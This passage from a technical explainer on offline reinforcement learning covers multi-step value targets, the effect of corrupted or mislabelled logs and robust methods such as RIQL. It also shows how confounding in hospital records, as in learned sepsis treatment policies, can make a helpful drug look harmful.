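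The same construction does cause trouble for long targets, for the reason given in the ledge example. Suppose the behaviour policy flips a coin at each decision and the state includes the flag. An n-step target that covers the whole episode averages over the later coin flips. It values a greedy first action at $1+5-100=-94$, because the ten later flips earn 5 on average, and a patient first action at about −94.9, because at least one later flip is almost certain to be greedy. The learner therefore chooses the greedy action first. One-step FQI with a table learns to be patient from the same log once the log contains enough episodes without a greedy action. About one episode in 2,000 is of this kind.

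### Shorter chains without the mistakes

At each recorded action, Xu and colleagues' own method, HQL, extends the target only if the critic assigns that action a value at least as high as that of the best of several actions drawn from a clone of the behaviour policy. This resembles Grigsby and Qi's filter, but it applies to the value targets instead of the actions the policy imitates.

In the main HQL experiment, 77% of the targets stayed at one step and none went beyond six. Without the filter, HQL was the weakest method on average. Across six OGBench tasks, HQL succeeded in 40% of attempts after training on the fixed logs and in 74% after a million more steps of online training. The best ordinary multi-step method reached 49% after the same online training. The logs contained 1 to 4 million transitions, so it is unclear how much the filter would benefit from a billion.

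Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, shorten the chain of estimates by splitting recorded routes in half. A 4,000-step route has value $\gamma^{4000}$, which is the product of the values of its two halves. Their method, DCRL, learns the values of short pieces first, then multiplies them to get the values of longer ones. With direct targets for pieces of up to 50 steps, a 4,000-step route needs seven levels of estimates, while 50-step returns need a chain of 79. The multiplication is exact only if transitions are deterministic.

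A recorded route may also be a detour, and multiplying the values of its pieces gives the value of the detour. DCRL therefore adds n-step targets, which favour shorter routes and can combine different trajectories. On ten standard OGBench tasks, the average score fell from 68 to 39 without the recursive splitting and to 45 without the n-step targets.

Jeon and Lee tested DCRL on Park and colleagues' four tasks and on a version with four cubes.

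| Task | Transitions | n-step value learning | SHARSA | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| humanoidmaze-giant | 1 billion | 78 | 42 | 93 |
| puzzle-4x5 | 1 billion | 92 | 90 | 100 |
| puzzle-4x6 | 1 billion | 53 | 55 | 87 |
| Four cubes | 100 million | 21 | 74 | 37 |
| Eight cubes | 1 billion | 0 | 15 | 5 |

DCRL comes close to solving the maze, the task with the longest horizon, but does much worse than SHARSA on the cubes, where the horizons are shorter. Jeon and Lee conclude that horizon length can't be the only difficulty. Hierarchical cloning's success with eight cubes suggests that another difficulty is representing the policy, which better value estimates alone would not fix.

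## Logs that record the wrong action or omit its reason

In nearly all the logs discussed so far, the recorded action was the one taken, and the state included everything that influenced both the choice and its outcome. In real logs, a nurse may enter the wrong dose, or a doctor may choose a drug because of something nobody wrote down. More data does not fix either problem, even if the log contains every action many times.

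### Swapped labels

Suppose a state has two actions with average rewards $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and the behaviour policy takes them equally often. Whoever keeps the log swaps the labels in a random fraction $q$ of the records. The records labelled "1" then average $(1-q)\mu_1+q\mu_2$, those labelled "2" average $(1-q)\mu_2+q\mu_1$, and the difference is

$$(1-2q)(\mu_1-\mu_2).$$

With 10% of the labels swapped, the estimated gap is 80% of the true one, and with 30% it is 40%. At 50% the gap disappears, and above that it reverses. Below 50%, FQI still finds the better action if the log is large enough, although its value estimates stay wrong. Because the gap is smaller, FQI needs roughly $1/(1-2q)^2$ times as much data, where $q$ is the fraction of labels swapped. This is about 6 times as much at $q=0.3$ and 100 times at $q=0.45$.

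Label errors distort value estimates much more for rare actions. If the behaviour policy takes one of two actions 1% of the time and 5% of all labels are swapped, 84% of the records labelled as the rare action describe the common one. The estimated difference in value between the two actions then falls to 16% of the true difference.

### When errors change the chosen action

When a log randomly swaps two actions, the better one still gets the higher estimated value, but errors that affect some actions more than others may change which action ranks first. Suppose three equally common actions earn 10, 9 and 0, and the log swaps the first and last in 20% of cases. FQI then estimates their values as 8, 9 and 2 and picks the second.

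When the rate of recording errors differs between states, FQI can choose the wrong action at an earlier state. Suppose "left" leads to a room with two buttons worth 10 and 0, and "right" leads to a room with buttons worth 8 and 0. If the log records the wrong button 30% of the time in the left room and never in the right room, FQI still picks the correct button in each room. But it values the left room at 7 and the right room at 8, so it always goes right and loses 2 points.

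A few errors can do even more damage when they depend on the outcome. In the next example, each of two actions occurs 100 times, but the log records 15 failures of action 2 as failures of action 1.

| Action | Successes in log | Failures in log | Success rate in log | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 55 | 52% | 60% |
| 2 | 50 | 35 | 59% | 50% |

Only 7.5% of the records are wrong, yet the ranking reverses, and it stays reversed in a log a million times as large.

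If the error rates are known, we can correct the bias. In the left room, the estimates are 7 and 3. Dividing their difference of 4 by $1-2q=0.4$ gives a corrected difference of 10. Their sum is still 10, so the corrected values are 10 and 0.

### The worst a few bad records can do

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* that if an adversary can arbitrarily replace a fraction $\epsilon$ of the transitions, no algorithm can guarantee a loss below the order of $dH\epsilon$. Here $H$ is the horizon and $d$ is the number of features or, in the tabular case, the number of state-action pairs. This bound does not depend on the size of the dataset.

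In the proof, the adversary concentrates its changes on the rarest state-action pair. With 100 states and four actions, some pair makes up at most 0.25% of the log. An adversary who may change 0.1% of all records can therefore change 40% of that pair's records and shift its average reward by 0.4. The learner can't distinguish a pair that is really that good from one whose records were changed. Random label errors cause a milder version of this problem, because they move records from common actions to rare ones.

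When the data have full coverage, Zhang and colleagues' robust version of FQI comes close to this limit without being given $\epsilon$, but its guaranteed bound on the loss still doesn't approach zero with infinite data. When coverage is partial, the algorithm also needs $\epsilon$ as an input. Suppose 5% of the records are for arm 1, all with a reward of 1, and the rest are for arm 2, with rewards averaging 0.5. Either arm 1 always gives a reward of 1, or it always gives 0 and someone has rewritten all its records. Both explanations fit the log equally well, and acting on the wrong one lowers the average reward by 0.5.

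*Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2025) extends such guarantees to problems with more features than records, provided that only a few features are relevant. The number of relevant features replaces $d$ in the bound, but a loss that depends on $\epsilon$ remains.

### Corrupting one part of the record at a time

Random errors are a less extreme assumption than an adversary with full knowledge of the problem. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) measured their effect in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*. They used logs from training runs of three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper, and corrupted one element at a time in 30% of the transitions. They added uniform noise of up to one standard deviation to states, actions and next states, and replaced rewards with random numbers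 between −30 and 30. They then tested the learned policies in the unaltered simulator.

An adversarial version for actions uses a trained critic to find the change, within the same limits, that most lowers the recorded action's estimated value. The log then pairs good outcomes with actions that do not produce them.

The table shows their scores averaged over the three robots, on a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert scores 100. EDAC is a pessimistic method that relies on the low estimates from a group of critics. RIQL is Yang and colleagues' repaired version of IQL.

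| Corrupted element | Cloning | EDAC | CQL | IQL | RIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, random | 25.7 | 77.1 | 50.8 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Actions, adversarial | 11.6 | 33.4 | 19.0 | 31.0 | 53.8 |
| Rewards, random | 23.8 | 15.2 | 57.6 | 59.1 | 70.5 |
| States, random | 21.5 | 1.0 | 23.7 | 33.5 | 39.4 |
| Next states, random | 23.8 | 0.7 | 9.9 | 18.6 | 57.6 |

Random errors in the actions did the least harm to most of the value-learning methods. This is probably partly because the noise averages to zero, like the noise in the hedging experiment, so a regression on the recorded actions can remove it. The noise is also small, since uniform noise of up to one standard deviation in 30% of the records increases the variance of the actions by only a tenth.

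Adversarial action errors hurt RIQL far more than random ones. When Yang and colleagues doubled the noise limit, RIQL still scored 82.9 on Walker2d and 92.7 on Hopper with random errors, but only 7.9 and 23.8 with adversarial ones. No other method reached 25 on either robot with adversarial errors. The share of wrong records was the same in both cases, although adversarial errors tend to be larger within the same limit.

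Random corruption reduced clean-data scores by an average of 0.4% for cloning, 31% for IQL and 69% for EDAC, though cloning's score was low to begin with. To find out what protected IQL, Yang and colleagues kept its value learning but trained the policy to follow the critic's gradient instead of imitating recorded actions. The modified version's score dropped to nearly zero on logs with all four kinds of corruption. Imitating recorded actions therefore limits how much a bad critic can harm the policy.

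Yang and colleagues also proved that the corruption adds a loss of at most order $\sqrt{\zeta/N}$ to IQL, where $\zeta$ measures the total corruption in $N$ records. They conclude that IQL is robust if $\zeta$ grows more slowly than $N$. But if the same process keeps producing errors in 30% of the records, $\zeta$ grows as fast as $N$, and the bound does not approach zero as $N$ grows.

### Repairing the learner or the log

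Wrong next states are so harmful because their estimated values enter the targets. A robot that was walking may appear to have landed in an impossible position, whose estimated value can be wildly wrong. RIQL makes three changes to IQL:

1. It rescales all state variables to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. It fits the critics with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors below a threshold and linear above it, so a few enormous errors no longer dominate the fit.
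3. It trains three or five critics and uses a low quantile of their estimates. Critics disagree more about corrupted records, so these get lower values and less weight in the policy.

In tests with all elements corrupted at once, the Huber loss contributed most to RIQL's performance. However, Yang and colleagues chose RIQL's settings separately for each robot and each kind of corruption, and someone with a real log rarely knows which kind it contains.

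RIQL also needs a fair amount of data. In *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) kept only 1% or 10% of the trajectories for most of their tasks. With random action errors, RIQL averaged 28.0, barely more than cloning at 26.6, while an unmodified Decision Transformer reached 38.5. Their own variant, Robust Decision Transformer, reached 56.3. When a recorded action differs unusually strongly from the model's prediction during training, this variant permanently replaces the action with the prediction.

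This kind of correction is risky when good actions are rare. A very good action that the behaviour policy took once in a thousand times also looks like an outlier, so the program may replace it with the usual mediocre one.

*ADG* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repairs the log before any policy training. One diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, estimates how noisy each record is, given the steps before and after it. A second trains on the records that look clean and reconstructs the others. With random errors in states, actions and rewards together, this raised the average score of IQL from 19.0 to 34.0, RIQL from 22.9 to 37.0, and Robust Decision Transformer from 51.8 to 55.7. Liu and colleagues also found that deleting the corrupted records did not fully restore performance, especially in small datasets, because the deletions break up the trajectories.

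In *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Xu and Chen (2025) improved both IQL and RIQL by changing only the optimiser. The new optimiser searches for network weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

Some experiments on "corrupted" data use accurate logs. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) changes the data-collection rule to replace 20% to 40% of the actions with random ones. If the robot carries out those random actions, the log is accurate and the experiment tests action noise rather than recording errors.

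### A drug that looks harmful

A log can also mislead when every entry is correct. Suppose half the patients in a hospital are severely ill and half are mildly ill. Doctors can see how ill each patient is, but the log does not record it. A drug raises survival from 40% to 60% in severe cases and from 90% to 95% in mild ones. Doctors give it to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones.

| | Given the drug | Not given the drug |
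|---|---|---|
| Survival, severe cases | 60% | 40% |
| Survival, mild cases | 95% | 90% |
| Share of severe cases in the log | 90% | 10% |
| Survival in the log | 63.5% | 85% |

The drug helps everyone, but in the log it appears to lower survival by 21.5 percentage points. The difference is confounded by severity, which influences both treatment and outcome but is unobserved by the learner. Coverage is perfect, since half the patients get the drug. With a million patients, the standard error of the difference is below 0.1 points, so FQI will almost certainly withhold the drug.

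FQI would predict 85% survival for its policy, but actual survival would be 65%, compared with 74% under the doctors. A clone trained without the outcomes would give the drug to a random half of the patients and achieve 71%. It does worse than the doctors because its choices don't depend on who needs the drug, but it avoids FQI's false inference from the outcomes. Pessimism doesn't correct that inference, because its penalties are tiny when both actions have half a million records.

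### Learned treatments for sepsis

Intensive care records omit many of the reasons for treatment decisions. Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The best-known attempt to learn doses from hospital records is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. It divides the records into four-hour blocks, sorts patients into 750 states and doses into 25 combinations, and solves the resulting table much as FQI would.

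*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to such recommendations, cites an estimate that models of this type could cut mortality from around 13% to around 5%. The reliability of an estimate from past records depends on the assumption that the state contains the doctors' reasons. In the drug example, the same kind of calculation predicts an 11-point rise in survival under a policy that actually lowers survival by 9 points.

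A learned policy can be harmful even if patients do better when their doctors happened to do what it recommends. In the drug example, mortality is 15% among patients whose doctors agreed with the harmful policy and 36.5% among the others, because doctors mostly withheld the drug from patients who were less ill. Such comparisons are another common argument for learned policies. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), for example, reports that mortality was mostly lower when the clinicians' doses were close to the model's.

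In 2018, Omer Gottesman and colleagues reported that learned sepsis policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients, which makes little clinical sense. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The log contained almost no untreated patients who were equally ill, so the algorithm had hardly any evidence against minimal treatment and selected it. This is an extrapolation error, which more varied data could correct. Confounding can produce the same recommendation, but more data of the same kind would not correct it.

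Komorowski and two other developers of the AI Clinician co-wrote that critique. They also contributed to 2019 guidelines for checking whether the learner had access to every variable behind the doctors' decisions, and how many recorded patients were really treated as the new policy recommends. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues nevertheless maintained that their system had shown how reinforcement learning could make useful recommendations. These positions are compatible, since a recommendation can be worth testing without being proven. But none of this shows how much of the predicted benefit is due to confounding.

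Dividing time into blocks can also hide the reason for a treatment. If a patient's blood pressure is low at noon and a vasopressor given at one o'clock brings it back to normal by two, the average from noon to four looks fairly normal, and the log seems to show a doctor treating a patient who didn't need it. *Off by a beat* (2026) by Shengpu Tang, Jiayu Yao and colleagues examines such misalignment in sepsis data, and *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) studies the conversion to regular time steps in a simulated trial.

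### Checks before training

The most direct way to find recording errors is to compare a sample of the log with an independent source, such as an infusion pump's memory or a robot's motor sensors. If 5% of the recorded actions are wrong, checking 1,000 of them is enough to estimate that rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. The sample should include enough records of each action and each outcome, because the error rate can be high for rare actions or failures even when the overall rate is low.

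Without a second source to check the log against, a model can predict each action from the states before and after it, and the prediction can be compared with the logged action. For example, a logged "brake" is suspicious if the speed rose. This works well for machines that move predictably, but much less well for patients, who may respond differently to the same dose. It also can't detect a consistent error, such as a sensor that always reads 10% too high.

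Confounding is harder to find because the log can be accurate and complete in every column. The analyst can ask the people who made the decisions what they looked at, then check whether the state includes it. The analyst can also test recorded information that the state leaves out, such as a nurse's earlier assessment. If it helps predict both the treatment and the outcome among patients in the same state, the state is missing something. If a previous randomised trial found that a drug helped similar patients but the drug appears harmful in the log, confounding is a likely explanation.

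Passing these tests does not prove that a log is free of confounding. The drug log would look the same in a hospital where all patients were equally ill and the drug itself reduced survival from 85% to 63.5%. Without further assumptions, the log gives only a range for each action's survival rate. Half the patients received the drug and 63.5% of them survived, so if everyone had received it, between 32% and 82% would have survived, depending on how the other half responded. If no one had received it, the range would be 42.5% to 92.5%. With two actions, such ranges always overlap, so choosing between the actions requires an assumption about how strongly hidden reasons influenced the decisions.

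Random decisions remove the need for that assumption, because a coin flip has no hidden reason. In the drug example, doctors would have to decide about 63% of cases by coin flip before the drug looked beneficial in the combined log. Far fewer coin flips are enough if the log marks them, because the analyst can then use only those cases. With 10,000 marked coin flips, the estimated survival rates would be close to the true 77.5% with the drug and 65% without it, and the standard error of the difference would be about 0.9 percentage points.
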